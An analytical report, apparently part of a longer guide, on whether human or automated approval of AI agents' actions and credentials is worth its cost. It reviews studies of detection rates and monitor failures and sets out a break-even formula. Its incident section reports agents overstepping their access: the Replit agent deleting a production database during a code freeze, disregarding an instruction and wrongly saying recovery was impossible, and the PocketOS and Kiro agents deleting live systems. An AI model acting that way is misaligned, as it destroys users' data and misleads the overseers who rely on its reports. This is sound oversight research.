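Purposes are difficult for a different reason, which is that two organisations may disagree about what "billing" or "fraud prevention" includes. One hospital might count a call to an insurer as "care coordination", while another might count it as billing. The common fields in Rich Authorization Requests don't include purpose, and all organisations don't share a vocabulary that a server could use to determine what each purpose permits. A hospital can write its own list of purposes and specify the record fields that each one allows. Its software can then refuse a billing request that includes a diagnosis. But if an insurer's agent asks for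 records for "care coordination", the hospital's reviewer can't be sure what the insurer means, though she can still limit the record fields and the number of patients.

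## How often reviewers catch bad requests, and when review is worth its cost

A finance controller who sees every field of a request can still approve a payment she should have stopped, or refuse a legitimate one. Whether her company should have her review requests at all depends on how often she makes each mistake and on what her time is worth.

Most of the recent evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer and ask permission before doing anything risky. A developer may answer dozens of these prompts a day, each about a single command, so the results apply most directly to action approval. They apply only loosely to a controller who approves two or three tokens a week, because she has more time for each one.

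### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 percent of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97 percent. The company infers that many users are approving by reflex.

They may be, but the approval rate can't establish it. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, and f the share of harmless requests that she wrongly refuses. Then

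approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)

When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats harmless ones, so it is a poor measure of whether she catches the harmful ones. Suppose 1 request in 5,000 is harmful and she wrongly refuses 2 percent of the harmless ones. She approves 97.98 percent of all requests if she catches every harmful one, and 98.00 percent if she catches none.

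OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to a software reviewer instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves 99.1 percent of the requests it receives. Because the reviewer is software, fatigue can't explain the high approval rate.

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic says users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The same people evidently push back more when they have something substantial to read. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

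Users also turn the prompts off as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the rise partly to growing trust. It also notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

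### What people catch

Measuring d requires knowing which requests were harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

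This is the largest direct measurement among the recent studies, and it is discouraging for action approval. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless prompts they refused. A tester who refused 13.6 percent of all prompts at random would have scored the same. The decline over a session could exaggerate fatigue, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent verification of the company's safety claims.

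People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry and analysed data from 113 of them. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

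Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 percent. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and they made only 18 decisions. Nearly two in five of these concerned an action the assistant should not have taken, which reminded participants to keep looking. A controller who sees one bad request in 5,000 gets no such reminder. Some of the actions Yan counts as overreach were also matters of preference. When the assistant wanted to phone the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 participants agreed, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea.

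A second group in the same experiment received only ten prompts, because a model approved eight harmless actions for them. These participants still saw all seven unnecessary actions and blocked 53.9 percent of them, no more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Removing harmless requests therefore doesn't guarantee that people will review the rest more carefully, at least over a session of a few minutes.

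The third group tested pre-approved policy. Before the day began, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions sent to them for approval. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually. Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment can't identify which part of the design caused the difference.

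A finance controller could spend a week testing a draft rule against last quarter's payments, but these participants had not done that. The result is therefore evidence against relying on rules that people write quickly. It also suggests that people will put off the decision if they are allowed to, and a policy that refers most requests to a person still leaves that person to decide them.

Developers' own accounts fall between the results of the two experiments. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so developers probably review requests less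 carefully than they report.

However, their attention varied with the request. About 77 percent said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do when a request is unexpected. Such a reviewer could have a low d across all requests but a much higher one for the requests that matter. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous commands, even though these were supposedly the kind that gets a closer look.

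Even a careful reviewer can miss a bad request if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall in both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. These are all reports of failures, so they don't show how often review succeeded.

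The same problems occur outside AI agents. Older studies of Android phones, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Research on security warnings found that people paid less attention as warnings were repeated. A manager who has to certify the access rights of sixty employees in one afternoon faces much the same conditions.

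### How software reviewers compare

In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. These included 800 that human testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the automated reviewer would have allowed. The automated reviewer's detection rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The company's earlier tests used a mixture of real and artificial requests. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 9 of 52 real actions (17 percent) in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Because that last sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

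According to Anthropic, in the cases the software missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A person reviewing the request can make the same mistake, but the user who gave the instruction knows what they meant.

OpenAI reports similar rates. Its reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3 percent of attacks that used hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

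These results come from companies testing their own products, and independent tests have found worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately vague tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the intended target or the acceptable risk was not. They found that 81 percent of the unsafe actions went through. Many never reached the automated reviewer, because the agent edited files inside the project, which the system allows without a check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's figures, because the tasks were so different. Their test also predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

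Other models make the opposite mistake and hold authorised actions. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and settings on 106 workplace decisions drawn from public incidents. They allowed 1.0 percent of the unsafe actions but held 28.1 percent of the authorised ones. In one case, an agent requested approval to send a single debt notice, and signed checks confirmed that the notice was lawful. The scenario resembled a well-known scandal over unlawful debt notices, and 24 of the 30 combinations held the notice.

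Both error rates depend on the requests, so a company can't assume that a published figure for a human or software reviewer applies to its own ledger.

Evidence from real use agrees with Anthropic's experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

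### What review costs

The easiest drawback of review to measure is the time it takes. Yan's participants needed 142 seconds for 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That is quick, but it is too short to phone a supplier. A controller who checks the account number against the file will need minutes for each request.

Waiting for approval can waste more time than the review itself takes, because the agent and everyone who depends on it may have to stop. In OpenAI's illustration, manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of every 10,000 actions, while the software reviewer did so for only three. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automated review complete about 25 percent more sets of code changes, although keen users may have adopted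 it first.

The best-known evidence on approval delays predates AI agents. For its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) group asked about a thousand people who work with software whether an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes before release. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA also checked whether outside approval reduced the share of changes that failed, and found no evidence that it did.

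That finding is suggestive at best. DORA relied on self-reports and recruited people partly through other respondents, so the sample may not represent the industry. It surveyed them only once, so it can't show whether approval boards hurt companies' performance or whether companies with fragile systems set up boards. One of its performance measures was the time a change takes to reach users, which an approval step lengthens by definition. These limitations don't explain as easily why approval had no visible effect on failures. But the boards were reviewing software changes, often without knowing the code well, and a controller who checks a payee's account number has a much simpler job.

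Wrong refusals are the third drawback of review. Yan's participants blocked 5.9 percent of the actions that their tasks required. Rule-based software also makes this mistake. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) reports that a set of rules for office tools wrongly blocked or held 7 of 205 safe operations, or 3.4 percent. The rules treated adding a tab to a spreadsheet like overwriting a large part of it, and they flagged "discard drafts" as risky. Needless questions like these also add to approval fatigue. The harm from a wrong refusal varies widely. A coding agent can often find another way to finish its work, but a supplier may stop deliveries if the controller refuses its payment.

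People find ways around reviews that annoy them. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that automatically approved some commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a common language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had also allowed every command that begins with "python".

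### The break-even test

These costs can be set against the losses that review prevents. Suppose that a request would go through automatically if nobody reviewed it. Three more quantities are needed:

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of requests that are harmful | 1 in 5,000 |
| L | Loss avoided by stopping a harmful request | $500,000 |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time and the delay, per request | $16 |
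| f | Share of harmless requests wrongly refused | 2% |
| B | Value of the work lost in a wrong refusal | $200 |

Without review, the company loses q·L per request on average. A reviewer who catches harmful requests with probability d reduces this to q·(1−d)·L, so she saves q·d·L. She costs c every time. She also refuses a fraction f of the harmless requests, which make up 1−q of the total, and each of those refusals costs B. Review therefore pays when

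q·d·L > c + (1−q)·f·B

Dividing both sides by q·L gives the lowest detection rate at which it pays:

d > [c + (1−q)·f·B] / (q·L)

With the invented figures, the average loss without review is $500,000 / 5,000 = $100 per request. Review costs $16 per request plus about $4 in wrongly refused work, or about $20 in total. To break even, the reviewer has to catch at least 20 / 100, or one in five, of the harmful requests.

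The controller can read the worst-case loss from the request, but L is usually smaller, because an agent that makes a mistake rarely does all the damage its scope permits. If she uses the worst-case loss as L, she will overestimate the value of review.

Now suppose the company narrows the token's scope and cuts L to $50,000. The average loss falls to $10 per request, while review still costs $20. Break-even d would be 2, but d can't exceed 1, so even if the reviewer caught every harmful request, the company would lose an average of $10 on each review.

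Narrowing the scope saves $90 per request without any review. A perfect reviewer of the broad request would save $100 and cost $20, for a net gain of $80. In this example, the company does better by narrowing the scope than by finding a perfect reviewer, as long as the narrowing costs less than $10 per request. Review is more useful where the scope is hard to narrow, as with the agent that repairs a live database.

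The next table puts published error rates into the formula, although those rates come from work quite different from credential approval. It uses the same invented values of q and B, and assumed costs of $16 for a human review and five cents for a software review. Anthropic does not say how often its testers wrongly refused harmless prompts, so the table uses an assumed rate of 2 percent.

| Reviewer | d | f | Net gain per request, L = $500,000 | Net gain per request, L = $50,000 |
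|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers hired by Anthropic | 13.6% | 2% (assumed) | −$6.40 | −$18.64 |
| Participants in the study by Yan | 59.6% | 5.9% | $31.80 | −$21.84 |
| Automated reviewer, real actions, tested by Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% | $82.15 | $7.45 |
| Automated reviewer, vague tasks, tested by Ji and colleagues | 29.7% | 31.9% | −$34.14 | −$60.87 |

At the higher stakes, the value of human review depends on whether the controller behaves more like Anthropic's testers or Yan's participants. At the lower stakes, human review isn't worth paying for in either case. Software can still be worthwhile at those stakes because it costs so little, as long as it rarely refuses good work. It loses that advantage on vague tasks, where wrong refusals alone cost $64 per request.

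Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of harmful requests in an experiment. Under the formula, review can be worth its cost even at that rate. If L is $5 million, the average loss without review is $1,000 per request, so a reviewer needs to catch only 2 percent of harmful requests to cover a $20 cost.

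ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5 Codex* reports that OpenAI applies a similar calculation to comments from its automated code reviewer. A comment is worth making if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the cost it saves, exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. That calculation starts once the software has found a possible fault, whereas the break-even test also has to cover all the requests with nothing to find, which is why q matters so much.

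### When the alternative is refusal

The comparison so far is between human review and letting every request through. If software has already picked out the doubtful requests and would refuse them unless a person stepped in, the alternative to review is refusing them.

If two of every 10,000 requests are harmful, software that catches 89 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 0.4 percent of the others will stop about 42 requests, nearly all of them harmless. If the company refuses all 42, it loses about 40 pieces of work worth $200 each, or $8,000. If the controller reviews them instead, she can save most of that work, but any harmful request she releases may cost $500,000. With these figures, her review is better than refusing all 42 only if she catches more than 99 percent of the harmful requests that reach her.

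Few reviewers are that good, so refusing a doubtful request is often safer than sending it to a person when losing the work would do little harm or the agent can try again with a narrower request. Asking the controller makes more sense when the work is valuable, such as a payment that keeps a factory supplied, and when she can find out something that the software can't, for instance by phoning the supplier.

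### How detection falls as volume rises

The formula treats d as fixed, but it can fall as a reviewer handles more requests. Anthropic's testers caught 17 percent of bad requests early in a session and 5 percent after fifty prompts. In the first example, that drop reduces the savings from review from $17 to $5 per request, while the cost stays at $20.

Suppose a controller catches 60 percent of harmful requests when she sees ten a day, and that her detection rate falls as the number grows:

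| Requests per day | d | Net gain per request | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | $40 | $400 |
| 50 | 30% | $10 | $500 |
| 200 | 10% | −$10 | −$2,000 |

Going from 10 requests to 50 adds only $100 a day, because the 40 extra requests make her less reliable on the first ten. At 200 requests, she does more harm than good. A company that decides about each kind of request separately won't notice this, since each new kind may pass the test on its own. Adding a category of harmless requests to her queue makes her less reliable on the others, even if she answers each new request in a second.

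Hiring more reviewers can keep each queue short, but the cost rises in proportion. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems already produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it. It is usually cheaper to remove low-value requests from the queue, either by letting software decide them or by narrowing the requested access until it no longer needs approval. One group in Yan's study answered fewer prompts but did not block more overreach, so it is worth checking whether removing requests helps.

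### What the formula omits

Review can deter bad requests as well as catch them. A dishonest clerk may not try to pay a friend's company if he knows the controller will see the request. In that case q is low because of the review, and may rise if a company measures it and then abolishes the review. Deterrence works less well on an agent that has misread an invoice, since the agent isn't weighing the risk of discovery.

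The formula also leaves out accountability, which supporters count among the benefits of an issuance gate. A company may want a named person to be responsible for a $400,000 payment even if she is unlikely to spot a fault in it. That accountability means less if she approves hundreds of requests a day.

Averages are misleading for losses that a company could not survive. A 1-in-5,000 chance of losing $3 million counts as $600 in the formula. But that loss could bankrupt a company with $3.2 million in its account, so the owners might sensibly pay much more than $600 to avoid the risk. They might also decide that no agent should have a credential that makes such a loss possible.

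The hardest number to estimate is q, the share of requests that are harmful. If the company audits 3,000 past requests and finds nothing harmful, q could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. If a harmful request causes a loss (L) of $500,000 and a review costs $20, reviewers would then need to catch only 4 percent of harmful requests (d) to break even. But the same audit can't rule out a q of 1 in 50,000, at which the average loss would be $10 per request and even a reviewer who caught every harmful request would cost more than the losses prevented.

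An attacker can also change q within a day, and may learn which requests reviewers tend to miss. The formula is more useful for showing which assumption determines whether review is worthwhile than for calculating an exact answer.

### Seeded test requests

An organisation can measure its own d much as Anthropic's vendor did, by planting requests it knows are harmful. For example, the security team might write a request to pay the packaging supplier at an account number with two digits swapped. The controller sees it on her usual screen among the day's real requests. If she approves it, the server identifies it as a test and issues no credential. The system records her decision either way, then shows her that the request was a test.

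The server has to carry out that last step reliably, because a test that issued a working token would be a real security failure. The test requests should also vary in difficulty. If they all name unfamiliar suppliers, the controller will soon learn to spot the tests, and the company will overestimate her ability to notice a changed account number.

The company should also plant harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one involving a supplier's new bank account that the company has already verified by phone. Otherwise, a controller who refused everything would get a perfect score. Part of Serdar and Mertayak's benchmark pairs well-known incidents with versions in which the evidence is reversed, so that the action becomes legitimate. Models judged 98.5 percent of the original incidents correctly but only 63.8 percent of the reversed versions. Similar pairs would let the company check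 whether a controller is reading the evidence or reacting to appearances.

Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If the controller catches 10 of 40 planted requests, her measured rate is 25 percent, but her true rate could be from about 14 to 40 percent. That range includes the break-even rate of 20 percent, so the company wouldn't know whether to keep the review. With 50 catches out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 20 to 31 percent. A small company would need to pool results from several reviewers or months.

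The tests may themselves raise a controller's d, because she has more reason to read carefully if she knows that one request in a hundred is a plant. That is a benefit if the company keeps planting requests, but it can't assume that a good score from a month of tests will last after they stop. It should also avoid using the results to punish individuals, or reviewers will protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, and f will rise.

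Other measurements come from ordinary records. A second person can re-examine a random sample of approved requests without hurrying, which gives a rough estimate of q. Refusals that a colleague later reverses indicate f. The log can also show how long each request waited and how long the reviewer had it open. If the controller approves most payments within two seconds, she can't be comparing account numbers. The company should also count standing permissions, including every "always allow" click, because the actions they allow never reach a reviewer.

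## What incidents show about where approval would have helped

Few companies publish how many bad requests their reviewers catch, so most public evidence about approval comes from cases where something went wrong. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to ask whether requiring a person's approval would have prevented them. It plausibly would have only if a person could have seen the request and found a reason in it to refuse.

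The second condition is harder to meet than it looks in hindsight. Anyone who knows the outcome would refuse to let an agent delete a live database, but an approver at the time can have good reason to refuse and still approve. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved clearly dangerous commands.

### A credential that only its user approved

Vercel, a web hosting company, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. The intruder used an access token for a Vercel employee's Google account, which Context.ai's AI product held. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker who had broken into Context.ai appears to have taken the token and used it to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

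From there the attacker took over the employee's Google identity and moved into Vercel's systems, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026), which draws on Vercel's bulletin. The attacker reached some customers' environment variables, which are settings a program loads when it starts and can include keys and passwords. VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* reports that these variables were classed as non-sensitive and that Vercel found no evidence of access to the sensitive ones. Someone claimed to be selling the stolen data for $2 million, but a timeline by the security company Trend Micro marks the sale as unverified.

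The employee who clicked "Allow All" approved this credential before it existed, but that employee also wanted the tool, so nobody independent looked at the request. An administrator would have seen that a company Vercel did no business with was asking for very broad access to a work account, which is a good reason to refuse or to offer much narrower access.

A written policy could have done the same by refusing every application not on an approved list. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the grant, although it has an obvious interest in saying so. Action approval looks less promising. The attacker's requests carried a valid token and could have passed for the AI product's ordinary work, so Google would have had to ask the employee about each one.

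### A token with more power than its creator knew

PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. A coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted both the live data and the backups stored with it.

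The agent used an API token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found the token in a file unrelated to its task. The technology site The Daily WTF quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete stored data, and that PocketOS would never have kept it in a file if anyone had known.

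The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account of what it did, but PocketOS and Railway agree on the main facts. On Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Railway later helped recover the data.

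Requiring approval to issue the token would probably not have prevented this incident. The only chance to review it was when PocketOS created it, for a stated purpose like "manage domains", which is so routine that a company might not send the request to a reviewer at all. A reviewer who did see it would have had to find out what the token actually allowed, which PocketOS itself didn't know. The agent later picked up a token that already existed, so there was no new request to approve. An expiry date would have helped more than an approver, because a token that lasted an hour would have stopped working before the agent found it.

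The deletion was much easier to judge than the credential. If Railway had asked Crane to confirm that he wanted to delete a volume (a unit of storage) containing live customer data, he would have had good reason to refuse, whichever token the agent was using. Only Railway could have asked, because PocketOS didn't know that the agent had a token that could delete the volume.

Railway chose a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, and Abdelwahab says the API now does too. A person still decides whether the deletion stands, but only after it has happened, when the mistake is obvious. This works well for deletions but doesn't help with stolen data, because the copying can't be reversed. According to a summary of his post on daily.dev, Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and asks the user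 to consent to a specific scope.

### Tokens stolen from a supplier

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held access tokens that connected the chatbot to each customer's other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Salesloft confirmed that attackers got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

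The attackers used the stolen OAuth tokens from 8 to 18 August. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected. The attackers exported records of users, accounts, support cases and sales opportunities, then searched them for passwords and keys to other services, according to CyberInsider's report on Google's investigation. The security company Wiz says they also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and Google said the theft involved no flaw in Salesforce.

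This case is relevant even though no AI agent misbehaved, because an agent that works with outside systems needs the same kind of standing connection, and a thief can steal it in the same way.

If all those customers had required an administrator to approve the Drift connection, most administrators would have said yes, because the request came from a known supplier and had an ordinary business purpose. A careful administrator might have asked why a website chatbot needed to read every support case, and narrower access would have reduced the loss. But no administrator could have known from the request that someone would break into Salesloft months later.

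Approving each query would have been impractical, but a person could have reviewed requests for large exports, since a request for the whole table of support cases would have been new behavior for the chatbot. Software could also have capped the number of records or accepted the token only from Salesloft's own servers. Either measure would have worked at any hour without a reviewer.

Customers also learned slowly what had happened. Salesloft told them on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft didn't mention in this first alert that the tokens had been stolen. Google publicly warned of the thefts on 26 August, eight days after the last date it gave for them. A customer able to revoke the token on the first day wouldn't have known there was a reason to.

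### Agents that already had the access

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services customers what they are spending, was interrupted. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how serious the interruption was and what caused it, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out both accounts. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

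Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on). It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer asked about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Amazon doesn't say in its statement how long the event lasted, and it doesn't mention a deletion.

The newspaper's sources and Amazon disagree less about access than about blame. The sources say AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". By either account, one person's access was enough to disrupt a live service.

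By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, so there may have been an approval step, but the engineer who set the task would have answered the request. A colleague who saw a plan to delete a working environment would have been more likely to object. A role with narrower permissions would have made the colleague's review unnecessary, provided that someone had noticed the original role was too wide.

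Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The wording suggests that colleagues review access before it is granted, rather than each change made with it. Amazon doesn't explain how the review works or say whether it has stopped anything.

A separate story about outages on Amazon's retail website is easy to confuse with this one. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It also says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. If so, limits on the tool's credentials would have made no difference, because a person acted on its advice.

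Replit's coding agent also did damage with access it already had. In July 2025 it deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin later recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him this wouldn't work.

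It isn't clear which credential the agent used or who granted it, but Masad's statement shows that an agent doing development work could reach the production database.

Lemkin had in effect asked for action approval, but only in an instruction to the agent, which disregarded it. If the database had held the deletion until he answered, he would probably have refused, since he had ordered the freeze. A separate production credential would also have helped, because the agent would have had to request it during the freeze, when almost any reason would have looked wrong. Replit later began separating development and production databases automatically and built a planning-only mode for the agent.

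### Which approval could have reached which incident

The next table gives a judgement on whether approval would have helped in each incident, based on whether a reviewer or a rule would have had grounds to refuse. None of the companies has published such an assessment.

| Incident | Approval at issuance | Approval of the action | Pre-approved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel: credential that nobody independent reviewed, later stolen | Likely to help, with an administrator as approver | Unlikely | Likely, by refusing unlisted applications |
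| PocketOS: credential broader than intended, found by the agent | Unlikely | Likely, if Railway had asked the owner | Possible, by making tokens expire |
| Salesloft Drift: stolen credentials | Unlikely | Possible, for large exports only | Possible, by capping exports |
| AWS: action within the engineer's permissions | Possible, if the reviewer noticed the wide role | Likely, with a second engineer | Likely, by barring deletions |
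| Replit: action within the agent's existing access | Likely, if production needed its own credential | Likely, if software enforced it | Likely, by blocking changes during a freeze |

Action approval would have helped most where an agent destroyed something, because a deletion is a single, conspicuous operation and a reviewer can see what it will do. It would have helped little in the two thefts, where people used valid tokens to reach data, much of it through requests that may have looked ordinary one at a time. The amount of data at risk in the thefts depended mostly on the scope that someone had agreed to months earlier.

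Requiring human approval to issue a credential can't prevent misuse of one that already exists, such as the token in PocketOS's file or those that thieves took from Salesloft. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents used credentials that nobody had issued to them. Approval also can't stop a harmful action within the scope that the approver accepted.

The gate would leave fewer credentials where an agent could find them, as its supporters can fairly point out. That benefit comes from making tokens expire quickly, which software can do without human approval. The gate also covers only the credentials that a company recognises as high-risk, and PocketOS didn't recognise this one.

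The policy column makes policies look more effective than they would have been, because it is easy to write a rule that would have prevented an incident once the incident has happened. A company writing its policy in advance would have had to anticipate code freezes, unlisted AI applications and bulk exports by a chatbot. Companies could most reasonably have been expected to have the simplest rules already, such as keeping development agents out of production.

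### Surveys of access and incidents

Case studies can't show whether broad access leads to more incidents in general, but a survey by Teleport (2026), which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, appears to show that it does. In the survey, 76 percent of organisations that gave AI systems excessive permissions reported an incident, compared with 17 percent of those that limited AI to what each task needed. Teleport describes this as 4.5 times as many incidents, though the figures compare the share of organisations that had at least one incident, not the number of incidents.

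Teleport commissioned the survey from Eleven Market Research, which in December 2025 interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that the sample was American and that "AI in infrastructure" covered much more than agents, including compliance automation and communication between machines.

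Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Across the whole sample, 59 percent of respondents reported or strongly suspected an incident. From that figure, we can estimate that about 146 organisations had excessive permissions and about 59 did not, assuming that every respondent belonged to one of the two groups and that Teleport counted incidents the same way throughout. Seventeen percent of the smaller group is only ten organisations, so its true rate could be from about 9 to 28 percent, still far below the 76 percent for organisations with excessive permissions.

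Teleport says elsewhere on its website that least-privileged access "can reduce" incident rates by up to 4.5 times, which treats the correlation as a cause. The same numbers could have several other explanations. A company that runs AI in more of its systems will tend to grant more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong. A company with generally careless security may have both broad permissions and frequent incidents. An incident may also change how a security chief answers the questions. One who has just dealt with an incident has probably discovered how much access the AI had, while one at a luckier company may believe that its permissions are narrow because nothing has tested them.

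Differences in detection could bias the result in the opposite direction. Companies that control access carefully may also watch their systems more closely and so notice incidents that others miss. The real gap would then be wider than the one in the survey.

Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) also reports an incident rate of 72 percent among organisations confident in their AI deployments and 33 percent among the rest. This difference is more likely to come from confident organisations deploying more AI than from confidence itself. The amount of AI deployed could also explain part of the gap in incident rates between broad and narrow access.

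Narrow access still plausibly prevents harm, because an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. The survey doesn't show how much harm it prevents, and it is even weaker evidence about human approval. Its questions covered how much access AI systems had, while the dispute is over who should agree to that access and when. Forty-three percent of respondents said that AI changes their infrastructure without human oversight at least once a month, but Teleport's announcement doesn't compare their incident rate with anyone else's. Teleport advises running controls at machine speed instead of relying on "human review cycles". That advice favours pre-approved policy and also suits the products Teleport sells.

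A company with many teams could get better evidence by giving narrow tokens to a random half of them and counting incidents in both groups for a year. Requiring human approval for a random half of each group would separate the effect of approval from the effect of narrower tokens.

### The incidents that nobody reports

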